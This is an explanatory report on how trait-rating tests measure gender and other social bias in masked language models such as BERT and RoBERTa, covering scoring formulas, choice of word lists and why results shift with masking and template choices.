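# Measuring social bias in masked language models with trait-rating tests, and why the results are fragile

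## What a trait-rating test of a masked language model is

A trait-rating test checks whether a masked language model links words for character traits, such as "gentle" or "bold", more closely with one social group than with another. Masked language models predict hidden words in a sentence, so researchers hide the word for the person in a sentence like "she is gentle" and record the probabilities the model gives to "she" and "he" in the gap. They repeat this over many traits and sentences. If "gentle" raises the probability of female words more than that of male words, they count gentleness as a trait the model links with women.

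The method dates from 2019. It is inexpensive to run, needs no human raters and produces a numerical score, but the same model can appear to lean toward men, toward women or neither, depending on seemingly minor choices of wording.

### Predicting a hidden word

A masked language model is trained to fill in missing words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the positions in their training text at random and replaced most of the words there with a placeholder, MASK. In their example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is MASK", and the model has to recover "hairy". (They replaced one in ten of the chosen words with a random word, as in "my dog is apple", and left another one in ten unchanged.) The model can use the words on both sides of the gap, whereas GPT-type models use only the words before it.

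The units are tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. Common words have their own entries, and the software splits rarer words into pieces called subwords. For example, BERT, whose vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens, receives "flightless" as "flight" plus "less". Which pieces exist depends on the statistics of the training text, as Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) explain in *RoBERTa*, and their model has a different vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a bias test, "she" fills one gap, but a rarer word for a woman may fill two or three, and the tester then has to combine several probabilities into one. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, multiply them, which is common practice.

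Take "MASK is gentle". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version of BERT, and passes the lists through a stack of layers in which every position draws on every other. By the last layer, the list at the masked position reflects the words "is gentle". From it the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

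$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only "she", "he" and "it", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A real model spreads the same total of 1 over its whole vocabulary. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which BERT predicts the word after "the beginning of a beautiful". It puts high probability on "day" and "life", and lower probability on many other words, including "future", "story" and "world". The probability of "she" therefore depends on the scores of all the other words that could fill the gap, not just "he", so it means little without a comparison.

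### Four model families

Shrestha and colleagues ran their test on four families of models. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) chose the same four in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. A model's size here means its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training text | Main change from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
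| BERT | 110 (base), 340 (large) | 16 GB: books and English Wikipedia | |
| RoBERTa | 125 (base), 355 (large) | Over 160 GB: BERT's text plus news, web pages and stories | More text, longer training |
| ALBERT | 12 (base), 18 (large) | BERT's text, with more added for the best results | Layers share one set of parameters |
| DistilBERT | 66 | BERT's text | Half the layers, trained to imitate BERT |

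These differences give some reason to expect different test results. News articles from 2016 to 2019 make up nearly half of RoBERTa's training text (76 GB), so RoBERTa learned from a different mix of sentences about men and women than BERT did. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, kept the 24 layers of BERT-large but made them all reuse the same parameters, which cut the parameter count by a factor of about 18. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT to reproduce BERT's full set of probabilities, including the small ones for unlikely words, so it probably learned at least some of BERT's associations. All four models learned from text written no later than 2019.

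### The parts of a test

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) introduced the test in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. In their example, "he is a programmer", they call "he" the *target* and "programmer" the *attribute*. Shrestha and colleagues, who apply the method to personality and character, swap these terms, calling the gendered word the attribute and the trait the target.

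In this report, a *group word* names a social group or a member of one ("she", "father", "Muslim"), and a *trait word* is an adjective for character or personality. A *template* is a sentence frame with one slot for a group word and one for a trait word. A *probe sentence* is a template with both slots filled.

Suppose a tester picks the group words "he" and "she", the trait words "gentle", "bold" and "calm", and the template "GROUP is TRAIT". The tester first masks both GROUP and TRAIT and records the probability the model gives each group word, called its *prior*. The tester then fills in each trait in turn, masks only GROUP, and records the new probabilities. For each trait, a group word's *association score* is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its prior, and the *gap* is the score for "he" minus the score for "she". The probabilities below are invented to keep the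 arithmetic easy.

| Sentence | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Score for "he" | Score for "she" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK is MASK | 0.20 | 0.10 | | | |
| MASK is gentle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| MASK is bold | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| MASK is calm | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 |

Two of the three traits come out as linked with women, even though "she" is not more probable than "he" in any row. This is because the test measures change from a baseline in which "he" is twice as probable as "she". With "gentle", the two words are equally probable.

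The gaps are then summarized in a single figure, such as their mean, which here is −0.17, on the female side. Another option is the share of traits that lean male, here one in three. Kurita and colleagues used that kind of figure for BERT with the pronouns "he" and "she", and found that 80.0% of 234 positive adjectives and 78.9% of 292 negative ones leaned male. Because the two rates are almost the same, it is hard to read them as a flattering or unflattering picture of men.

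Finally, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether the mean score shows bias. A tester who looks only at the sign of the mean would call the imaginary model biased toward linking these traits with women. But the mean, −0.17, is only about half its standard error, so a test of whether it differs from zero by more than chance would not detect bias.

Published tests are much larger than this. Shrestha and colleagues used 94 pairs of group words and six templates, which produced an average of well over a thousand probe sentences per template. Longer sentences also need more masking. In "The lady is known for her empathy", they mask "her" as well as "lady", because the pronoun would reveal the gender of the masked noun.

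### Where these models are in use

Chatbots use a different design, which predicts text from left to right and has taken over most general-purpose work. BERT and its relatives are still used for narrower tasks. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists text classification, sentiment analysis and the recognition of names in text among their uses. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends them when the input is bounded and the output is a label, a passage extracted from a text or a search score. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) adapted BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT to classify texts, ran them as cloud services and compared them with prompting GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison suggests that developers still consider both designs, though it doesn't show how many choose the older models.

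Trait ratings are a worry because language models can be used to assess people. *When LLM meets Fuzzy-TOPSIS for Personnel Selection through Automated Profile Analysis* (Hoque, Karim and colleagues, 2026) adapted DistilRoBERTa, a compressed RoBERTa, to rate and rank software engineering applicants, with up to 91% accuracy on experience and on the overall rating. This is a research system and does not show what employers do. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier work that applied such models to job applications, interviews and résumés, and work in psychology that estimated personality from social media posts.

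In nearly all these uses, the developer first *fine-tunes* the model. Devlin and colleagues describe adding a small output layer for the desired labels and then adjusting all the parameters on labelled examples, which took them at most an hour on one specialised processor. The resulting classifier no longer fills gaps in sentences. But the trait-rating test uses the model's gap-filling output from before fine-tuning, so a score is at best indirect evidence about the system that sorts the résumés.

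Masked diffusion models, a newer family that includes LLaDA and Dream-7B, also predict hidden words, but they do so over repeated rounds to generate text (*Learning When to Commit*, 2026). Some now run in production, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

### Association, stereotype and harm

A gap of −0.69 for "gentle" means that, in one sentence frame, the trait raised the probability of "she" more than that of "he". This is a statistical association, so we can't tell from it why the probabilities changed this way. The training text may have described women as gentle more often, or the sentence may favour "she" for a reason unrelated to gentleness.

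A stereotype is a belief about a group that many people in a society share. An association in a model may match a stereotype, contradict it or correspond to nothing that anyone believes. Stereotypes need not be negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, mention the ideas that Asian people are good at maths and that women are caring, which sound like compliments but can still do harm. They found that some researchers define stereotypes as common beliefs and others as negative beliefs, so two tests of stereotyping may measure different things.

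A model causes harm when its use hurts people, for instance when a screening system ranks a woman lower than an equally qualified man. Treating groups equally does not rule out harm. A model that wrote equally nasty things about every group would pass a test for differences between groups, but few companies would want to release it. Not everyone counts a difference as bias, either. Shrestha and colleagues note that computer scientists tend to treat unequal ratings as bias, while psychologists record differences between men and women without necessarily calling them bias.

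### What a test is meant to measure, and how

Social scientists call what a test is meant to measure the *construct*, and the procedure that turns it into a number the *operationalisation*. In the small example above, the construct might be "the model's tendency to stereotype women as gentle", and the operationalisation is a difference of two logarithms, from one template and two pronouns. That difference can be calculated correctly and still fail to measure the tendency.

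Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used this distinction to review 90 bias tests from 77 papers. One of the tests, by Ahn and Oh, has a model fill the gap in "People who came from MASK are pirates" and counts it as ethnic bias if the model gives some countries a higher probability than others. But an unbiased model could be defined as one that gives every country the same probability, one that leaves each country's probability unchanged when the word "pirates" is added, or one that favours countries with a coastline, such as Somalia, over landlocked ones, such as Austria. The sentence alone doesn't determine which definition is right. Someone designing a trait test has to make the same choice. They may want "gentle" to affect "he" and "she" equally, or may want the model to agree with what people report about themselves in personality questionnaires.

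Many testers had not stated that choice in writing. In 22% of the tests the reviewers could not tell how a good model was supposed to behave, and in 11% they could not tell what bias the test was about. These percentages are approximate because they rest on judgements about clarity, mostly made by one reader per paper. The reviewers say they read generously, which suggests the true rates are no lower. Many of the 90 tests score freely written text, but 35 compare the probabilities of group words across sentences, the family that includes trait-rating tests.

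Other gaps limit how far the results generalize. In 68% of the tests, researchers examined only the pretrained model, without considering an application. In 42%, they examined a single model, so readers cannot know whether the finding holds for others. English was the only language in 87%. In 66%, researchers wrote the prompts themselves or borrowed prompts that other researchers had written, and few asked members of the groups concerned to check them.

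The most common omission concerned the words chosen to stand for a group. Researchers gave no reason for their choice in 71% of the tests, and did not list the words in 20%. Without the list, nobody can repeat the test or check whether a score for "women" came from "she", "mother" or some other word with associations of its own.

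## Choosing the traits and the group words

Testers have to choose the trait words and the group words before running the model. They can take the traits from lists that psychology researchers compiled for two different purposes. Some lists record what people believe about social groups, including Katz and Braly's adjective checklist (1933), the dimensions of warmth and competence, and the 16 opposed pairs of the Agency-Beliefs-Communion (ABC) model by Koch and colleagues (2016). Others describe how individual people differ, including Goldberg's markers for the "Big Five" personality dimensions (1992) and the four character dimensions of Cawley, Martin and Johnson (2000).

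| Inventory | What it is meant to capture | Sample words |
|---|---|---|
| Katz–Braly checklist | Traits that people assign to ethnic and national groups | industrious, musical, superstitious |
| Warmth and competence | Whether people see a group as well-meaning, and as capable | tolerant, trustworthy; confident, intelligent |
| ABC model | What sets social groups apart in people's minds | powerless–powerful, traditional–modern, cold–warm |
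| Big Five markers | How individual personalities differ | talkative, kind, organized, calm, curious |
| Character dimensions | Virtues | compassionate, tidy, courageous, patient |

### Lists of beliefs about groups

In 1933, Katz and Braly gave Princeton students a checklist of adjectives and asked them to pick those typical of different ethnic and national groups. Researchers have since repeated the exercise there about every twenty years. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, count the checklist among the few measures of stereotypes with a consistent record across groups. Over the decades, the stereotypes mostly became more favourable and students agreed on them less, so the beliefs of 1933 are a poor guide to current ones. The checklist also has no theory behind it, so a tester who borrows it can't tell which kinds of belief it leaves out.

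Katz and Braly argued that their students agreed too closely to have formed their views just by meeting members of the groups, and concluded that such prejudice was "largely a matter of public attitude toward a race name or symbol". A language model has only names and text to learn from, so it could plausibly pick up the same attitudes.

Fiske and colleagues supplied the missing theory. They argue that people who meet a stranger or another group want to know what the others intend and how able they are to carry it out. Warmth is perceived good intent, and competence is perceived ability. In nine samples, people rated groups that differed in gender, ethnicity, race, class, age or disability, and they rated many groups high on one dimension and low on the other. Common stereotypes portray housewives and elderly people as warm but not competent, and career women as competent but not warm.

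Mixed stereotypes make a single "positive traits" score unreliable. Suppose a model has a gap of −0.60 (toward women) for every warmth word and +0.60 (toward men) for every competence word. A list of 15 warmth words and 5 competence words gives a mean gap of −0.30. A list of 5 warmth words and 15 competence words gives +0.30, even though the model is the same and all the words are still positive. Scoring warmth and competence separately avoids this problem.

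Warmth and competence may still be too few dimensions, since later psychologists split warmth into trust and sociability. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) had people rate 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a person or group for trust, sociability and competence, on a scale from −3 to +3. One post about religious people scored 0 for trust but −3 for sociability. They point to an earlier lexicon of over 42,000 words and phrases with human ratings for warmth and competence, which would let a tester choose traits by their ratings instead of by intuition. But they warn that word lists miss meaning that depends on the sentence. Even with whole sentences to judge, their raters agreed only modestly about competence, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for trust.

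Koch and colleagues worked from data, dropping the traits that did little to capture stereotypes. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, applied the resulting pairs to BERT and RoBERTa:

| Dimension | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Agency (socioeconomic success) | powerless–powerful, low status–high status, dominated–dominating, poor–wealthy, unconfident–confident, unassertive–competitive |
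| Beliefs | religious–science-oriented, conventional–alternative, conservative–liberal, traditional–modern |
| Communion (close to warmth) | untrustworthy–trustworthy, dishonest–sincere, cold–warm, benevolent–threatening, repellent–likable, egotistic–altruistic |

The main reason to use this list is its coverage. Psychologists have tried it on a wide range of American groups, and Cao and colleagues could collect human ratings on the same pairs for comparison. It also treats "conservative" and "liberal" as two ends of a scale without treating either as better. However, the traits are vague. "Repellent", for example, is far more general than the stereotype of the angry Black woman, which no single pair expresses. Some entries, such as "poor" and "wealthy", describe circumstances more than character.

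Cao and colleagues score each pair by subtracting the left-hand word's association from the right-hand word's. The right-hand word is the favourable one in all six Communion pairs except "benevolent–threatening", so anyone averaging the six has to reverse the sign of that pair's score first.

### Lists of how individuals differ

Goldberg's and Cawley's lists come from the lexical approach, in which psychologists study the adjectives people use to describe one another. Shrestha and colleagues took 35 personality words from Goldberg, seven for each dimension: extroversion ("bold", "talkative"), agreeableness ("kind", "unselfish"), conscientiousness ("organized", "thrifty"), emotional stability ("calm", "relaxed") and openness ("curious", "creative"). They also took 47 character words from Cawley, covering empathy ("courteous"), order ("disciplined"), resourcefulness ("persistent") and serenity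 ("forgiving").

Psychologists have given Big Five personality questionnaires to men and women for decades, so a tester using the Big Five list can compare a model's gender gaps with the gaps in how people describe themselves. Goldberg's work also supplies opposites, such as "timid" for "bold". Cawley's list adds moral words that the Big Five covers thinly, including "merciful", "scrupulous" and "courageous". But psychologists have done little research on gender differences with that list, so testers don't yet have human results to compare with a model's gaps on character traits.

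Neither list came from asking people about stereotypes, so a link between "thrifty" and men need not match any belief that people hold.

### How a trait list can mislead

Shrestha and colleagues used only positive words in their main tests. In a further test, which largely removed the lean toward women in one model, they added a negative opposite for each word and multiplied its score by −1, so that a link between men and "unkind" would count like a link between women and "kind". This requires every word to have a good or bad direction, and three of the words have both:

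| Word | Positive for | Negative for |
|---|---|---|
| liberal | empathy | order |
| conservative | order | empathy |
| assertive | extroversion | serenity |

The word "liberal" probably means generous when it appears beside "charitable" in a list of virtues, so its opposite would be "stingy". Using "conservative" as the opposite makes the pair look political, and any political association in the model then shifts the scores for empathy and order in opposite directions.

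Suppose "liberal" has a gap of −0.50 and "conservative" a gap of +0.50. For empathy, both count as −0.50, because the gap for "conservative" is reversed. Together they shift a simple average of the 26 words in the combined list by −0.04, toward women. For order, the signs flip, and the two words shift the average of 34 words by +0.03, toward men. These shifts are small because the lists are long. In a list of seven words, such as the positive ones for extroversion, a gap of +0.70 for "assertive" alone would shift the average by 0.10.

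Other entries conflict or overlap in less obvious ways. "Unemotional" counts as positive for emotional stability, but "unfeeling" counts as negative for empathy. "Genial" counts as negative for order because it is listed as the opposite of "austere". "Intelligent" appears under both resourcefulness and openness, so those two scores are not fully independent.

Some trait words have several meanings. Shrestha and colleagues point out that "She is clean" may be about hygiene, and they put the word "personality" into some templates partly to steer the model toward character. "Concerned", one of their empathy words, often just means worried. BERT-large gave "She is a concerned person" a pseudo-perplexity of 13.8, compared with 1.8 for "She is a considerate person" (the measure rises as a sentence becomes less expected). Other entries are phrases, such as "not envious", which makes sense in a questionnaire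 but is awkward in "my father is a … person".

### Choosing group words

A tester comparing men and women could use only "he" and "she", a few everyday nouns, or a long list of gendered terms. On BERT-large, Shrestha and colleagues compared seven common word pairs, including "daughter" and "son", and "girl" and "boy", with the 94 pairs they had adapted from earlier work.

| Dimension | Gap, 94 pairs | Gap, 7 pairs |
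|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Order | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Resourcefulness | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Serenity | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Extroversion | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Emotional stability | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.31 |

All nine gaps shrink but stay on the male side, and their ranking changes. Emotional stability has the largest gap with the long list but only the sixth largest with the short one, where order has the largest.

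Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice of group words matters only slightly, because the effect sizes hardly changed. The effect size, written *R*², is the share of the variation in association scores that gender accounts for. In a plain comparison of two equally large groups,

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4s^2}$$

where *d* is the gap and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of scores within each group. For empathy, *R*² lay between 0.03 and 0.06 with both lists. If it was 0.035 each time, a gap of 0.99 implies a spread of about 2.6, and a gap of 0.39 a spread of about 1.0. This simplifies their regression, but it shows how both findings can hold. The long list seems to produce larger differences between the sexes and also much more scatter within each sex. Their conclusion is reasonable for the question "is there more than a small bias?" For a tester who reports only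 the raw gap, the choice of list changes the empathy result by a factor of 2.5.

The scatter is unsurprising given the words in the long list. The list includes "mother" and "father", but also "sistren", "suitress", "seamster" and "divo", which rarely appear in a model's training text. The 94 entries on the female side include only 84 different words, with "lady" appearing four times. The male side, as printed, includes the misprint "mentleman" next to "gentleman".

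Many of the pairs are not equivalents. "Governess", a woman who teaches children in a private home, is paired with "governor", "minx" with "stud", "mezzo" with "baritone", and "ballerina" with "ballet dancer", which is not a male word. Fixing individual pairs would not be enough, because the regression that Shrestha and colleagues use compares all the male words with all the female words and ignores the pairing. If the female list has more words for servants and the male list more words for officials, a gender gap for "confident" may partly reflect occupation or rank.

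For people who use neither "he" nor "she", they added the invented or rare pronouns "co", "vi", "xe", "cy" and "ze". These words rarely appear as pronouns in texts from before 2020. Some also have other uses, since "co" is a prefix and an abbreviation for "company", and "vi" is a Roman numeral. A low association score may therefore come from the word's rarity or its other meanings. The comparison also sets five pronouns against lists made up almost entirely of nouns. These problems make the large gaps they report for ALBERT harder to interpret.

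### Evidence that word lists change the result

*Bad Seeds*, by Antoniak and Mimno (2021), is the most thorough study of this problem. They collected 178 lists of "seeds", the words that stand for a group or a concept, from 18 highly cited papers. Where they could trace the lists' origins, the most common sources were earlier bias research and the text collection under study (seven papers each), followed by the social sciences (six).

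Antoniak and Mimno then tested word lists on word embeddings, which are older than masked language models. An embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and researchers measure bias by how close the numbers for two sets of words are. Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia, and two genres of Goodreads book reviews, using 20 random resamples of each. They expect their findings to carry over to models like BERT, which seems likely, but they did not test this.

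One experiment tested how the choice of word list could affect a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. It measured how close each of six published lists of female words lay to a list of unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so the scholar would find no difference between the genres with some lists and a large one with others.

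In a further experiment, Antoniak and Mimno tested whether two opposed lists can be separated at all. They computed the direction that separates the lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and measured the distance between the lists' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. Family words and pronouns ("sister", "she"; "brother", "he") scored 0.909. A long list of gendered terms scored only 0.375, so a longer list is not automatically safer. The long list includes "countrywoman", "diva", "abbess", "barwoman" and "maidservant", all of which are also among the 94 pairs.

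The lowest score, 0.050, went to surnames meant to stand for Black and white Americans. The two published lists of 20 names are identical except that one has "Howard" and the other has "Nelson". A tester who found no racial bias with these names would have learned almost nothing about the model.

Some trait and concept lists were circular. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it would show a link with women even if the text never described women doing housework. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds a stigma into the test. Antoniak and Mimno also cite earlier work on models that, like BERT, read words in context. In that work, different classes of group words, such as names and pronouns, gave different results, and sometimes the words picked out age instead of gender.

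Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewriting all the code because the original was not public. They confirmed most of the findings, including the wide variation among female word lists. They only partly confirmed Antoniak and Mimno's finding that the more alike two opposed lists are, the less well a single direction captures the difference between them (originally a correlation of −0.67 on Wikipedia text). The trend appeared again in Wikipedia and *New York Times* text, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

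Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a word list came from, publishing it in full with reasons, and repeating the measurement with a different list for the same concept. Repeating the measurement is the most useful of these for a trait-rating test, because the usual significance check shuffles the chosen words between groups and can't show how other words would change the result.

### Letting the model supply the traits

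In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) avoid using a fixed list of traits. They argue that any such list is partial and soon out of date, because people can list only the stereotypes they know of, and stereotypes differ between cultures and change over time.

Their method masks the trait instead of the group word. They give the model a question such as "Why are parents so MASK?" and collect its 200 most probable answers. Many of these answers would fit any group, so they re-rank the list by association score. The prior in this score is each answer's probability when the group word is masked too. For "why are old people so bad with", the top four answers were "memory", "math", "money" and "children" before re-ranking, and "memory", "alcohol", "technology" and "dates" afterwards.

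To check whether the answers match human stereotypes, Choenni and colleagues typed similar questions into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and saved the suggested completions. After cleaning the completions by hand, they had about 2,000 stereotypes of 274 groups, such as "funny" and "depressed" for comedians. They counted how many of these stereotypes appeared near the top of the answers from BERT, RoBERTa and three other kinds of model. Most models recovered stereotypes of countries best.

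The method can find associations that no tester thought of, and it still works when the model changes. Choenni and colleagues trained models further on 4,354 articles from each of five news outlets. RoBERTa's new answers for police officers included "cold" and "inept" after training on *New Yorker* articles, and "polite" and "loyal" after training on Fox News articles. About a thousand articles were enough to shift answers visibly. They caution that these answers are selected examples, too few for firm conclusions about the outlets.

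The method makes it hard to compare groups, however, because each group gets its own traits. If "strict" appears for parents and not for teachers, it may have been the 201st answer for teachers and just missed the cutoff. Choenni and colleagues get around this by using a published dictionary to count how many of a group's traits are associated with emotions such as anger or trust. But this brings back a human word list, which covers only 70–75% of the traits. Human choices also affect the check. The search engines offered no stereotypes of LGBTQ+ people, so the data cannot show whether the models have learned any. And a question that begins "Why are they so …" presupposes that the group shares a trait.

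## Scoring the link between a group and a trait

Once the words are chosen, a tester has to turn the model's probabilities into a score. The original method, the association score of Kurita and colleagues, masks the group word. Other researchers mask the trait, every word in turn, or nothing. This choice can change how biased a model looks, and sometimes the direction of the apparent bias.

### From probabilities to a gap

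For a group word *g* and a trait *t*, the association score is the natural logarithm of the group word's probability divided by its prior:

$$a(g,t)=\log\frac{P(g\mid t\ \text{shown})}{P(g\mid t\ \text{masked})}$$

A score of 0 means that the trait leaves the probability of the group word unchanged. The gap for the trait is then:

$$G(t)=a(\text{he},t)-a(\text{she},t)$$

Suppose that "he" has a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.45 in "MASK is gentle", and that their priors in "MASK is MASK" are 0.40 and 0.20. Then:

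$$a(\text{he})=\log\frac{0.30}{0.40}=-0.29,\qquad a(\text{she})=\log\frac{0.45}{0.20}=0.81,\qquad G=-1.10$$

The gap is easier to interpret as a change in odds. Before the trait appears, the odds of "he" against "she" are 2 to 1. Afterwards they are 2 to 3, which is one third as high. The logarithm of one third is −1.10.

The gap is also more dependable than either score alone. Each probability comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so if "gentle" makes "it" or "horse" more probable, the scores for "he" and "she" both fall. Subtracting one score from the other removes this effect, because both words share a softmax denominator. For one-token words, the gap depends only on the model's raw scores for "he" and "she".

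With longer word lists, testers average the scores within each group. Kurita and colleagues also compared pairs of opposed lists, such as career words and family words. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024), in *The BIAS Detection Framework*, write out the formula, which divides the difference between the two lists' mean gaps by the standard deviation of the gaps:

$$D=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T_1}G(t)-\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T_2}G(t)}{\operatorname{sd}_{t\in T_1\cup T_2}G(t)}$$

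Papers call *D* an effect size, but it is a different quantity from *R*². For career and family words in BERT, Kurita and colleagues found a *D* of 1.13. An older method, which measures how close the lists of numbers representing the words are, gave 0.50. Across five such comparisons, the difference was statistically significant every time with their score and never with the older method. One comparison tested whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, where the expected answer is not in dispute. But Kurita and colleagues also replaced many of the names and nouns used as group words with common words such as "he" and "she", because the originals made ungrammatical sentences, so some of the improvement may come from better words and not from the formula.

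### What dividing by the prior corrects

A model may favour "he" before it has any information about the person, for instance because its training text mentions men more often. The prior measures this preference, and dividing by it leaves the trait's effect.

This can reverse the result. For "calm" in the first worked example, "he" was more probable, but the gap was on the female side. The raw probabilities show which pronoun the model would put in the sentence, while the gap measures how far the trait shifted the balance between the two pronouns.

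Division also helps with rare group words. A word such as "seamster" has a low probability in almost any sentence, which lowers both the numerator and the denominator.

The correction is only as reliable as the prior, which comes from a sentence with almost no content and changes with the template. Kurita and colleagues' results give some reason for caution. About 80% of the positive and negative adjectives they tested leaned male, as did 88.5% of the job titles from the best-paid positions in a Maryland county and 84.0% of the entries in a list of technology skills. BERT may link all these things with men, but the prior for "he" could also be too low in these templates, which would push every entry toward male.

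### Masking the trait instead of the group word

Cao and colleagues use the same kind of score the other way round. They keep the group word, mask the trait, and compare the trait's probability with its prior:

$$a'(g,t)=\log\frac{P(t\mid g\ \text{shown})}{P(t\mid g\ \text{masked})}$$

In a coherent probability model, this gives exactly the same number. "Coherent" means that all the predictions follow from one joint distribution, a single table with a probability for every combination of group word and trait. The probability of a combination is then $P(g,t)=P(t)\,P(g\mid t)=P(g)\,P(t\mid g)$. Dividing by $P(g)\,P(t)$ and taking logarithms gives:

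$$\log\frac{P(g\mid t)}{P(g)}=\log\frac{P(g,t)}{P(g)\,P(t)}=\log\frac{P(t\mid g)}{P(t)}$$

The middle expression is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two words. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent.

If the prior of "gentle" in the earlier example is 0.02, "he" and "gentle" occur together with probability 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. The probability of "gentle" after "he is" is therefore 0.006 / 0.40 = 0.015, which is 0.75 times its prior, the same ratio as before. After "she is" the probability is 0.045, or 2.25 times the prior, so the gap is again −1.10.

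Masking the trait has a practical advantage. Both groups' scores contain the same prior, that of "gentle", so it cancels out of the gap:

$$G'(t)=\log P(t\mid\text{he})-\log P(t\mid\text{she})$$

The tester needs no baseline sentence to compare two groups, as long as both fit the same template.

### Why the two masks disagree

Masked language models are not coherent in this sense. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains why by counting probabilities. Suppose a language has two slots, one for "he" or "she" and one for "gentle" or "bold". The probabilities of its four combinations add up to 1, so three numbers fix the joint distribution. But with one word masked, a model separately predicts the probability of "he" given each trait and of "gentle" given each pronoun, which makes four numbers. The prior probabilities of "he" and "gentle" bring the total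 to six. All six can agree with a single joint distribution, but training does not force them to.

For *L* positions and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the joint distribution has $V^L-1$ free numbers, while the predictions made by masking one token at a time have $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$. A model that predicts text only from left to right avoids this mismatch because its predictions have exactly as many free numbers as the joint distribution.

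Young and colleagues measured the disagreement with an equation that any coherent model must satisfy. Written for a trait test, it becomes:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{gentle})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{gentle})}-\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{bold})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{bold})}=\log\frac{P(\text{gentle}\mid\text{he})}{P(\text{bold}\mid\text{he})}-\log\frac{P(\text{gentle}\mid\text{she})}{P(\text{bold}\mid\text{she})}$$

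The left side of the equation is the gap for "gentle" minus the gap for "bold" when the tester masks the pronoun. The right side is the same difference when the tester masks the trait. The researchers applied the equation to 7,431 sets of four word pairs from web text, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". On average, the two sides differed by 0.84 in the smaller version of RoBERTa and 0.79 in the larger one, a factor of about 2.2 in probability.

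This is about as large as many reported results. The nine gaps that Shrestha and colleagues found for BERT-large with their long word list ranged from 0.35 to 1.01. But those gaps are averages over many words, so disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel.

Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) offer evidence in *CONTESTS* on how far they cancel. They masked two neighbouring words and calculated the probability of the pair twice, once filling in the left word first and once filling in the right word first. The log ratio of the two results equals the difference between the two versions of the association score, $a'-a$. In all seven masked models they tested, including two sizes of RoBERTa, the differences were not centred on zero. The medians were close to zero, but the samples were large enough to detect very small shifts, with more than 85,000 word pairs per dataset for RoBERTa.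 The differences for individual pairs varied widely, though less in larger models.

Changing the mask may therefore change the score for a single trait while leaving an average over many traits about the same. Trait tests may also show larger differences between masks, because their templates keep the context fixed. When Wagner and colleagues kept the context fixed in artificial text and changed only the words, the differences had a larger mean and spread. Neither mask is the correct one, so a careful tester would calculate both scores and treat the difference between them as part of the margin of error.

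### Scores from the model's internal numbers

Two of the scores that Cao and colleagues compared do not use probabilities. The *contextualised embedding association test*, by Guo and Caliskan, uses the lists of numbers (vectors) that the model produces for each word. The test compares the directions of two vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a group word *g* and two opposed trait lists *T*₁ and *T*₂, the version that Cao and colleagues adapted is:

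$$\text{CEAT}(g)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T_1}\cos(\vec g,\vec t)-\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T_2}\cos(\vec g,\vec t)}{\operatorname{sd}_{t\in T_1\cup T_2}\cos(\vec g,\vec t)}$$

A word's vector changes with its sentence, so for each word the test uses 1,000 Reddit sentences that contain it. This replaces artificial templates with ordinary writing. It also means the result partly reflects how Reddit users write about the group.

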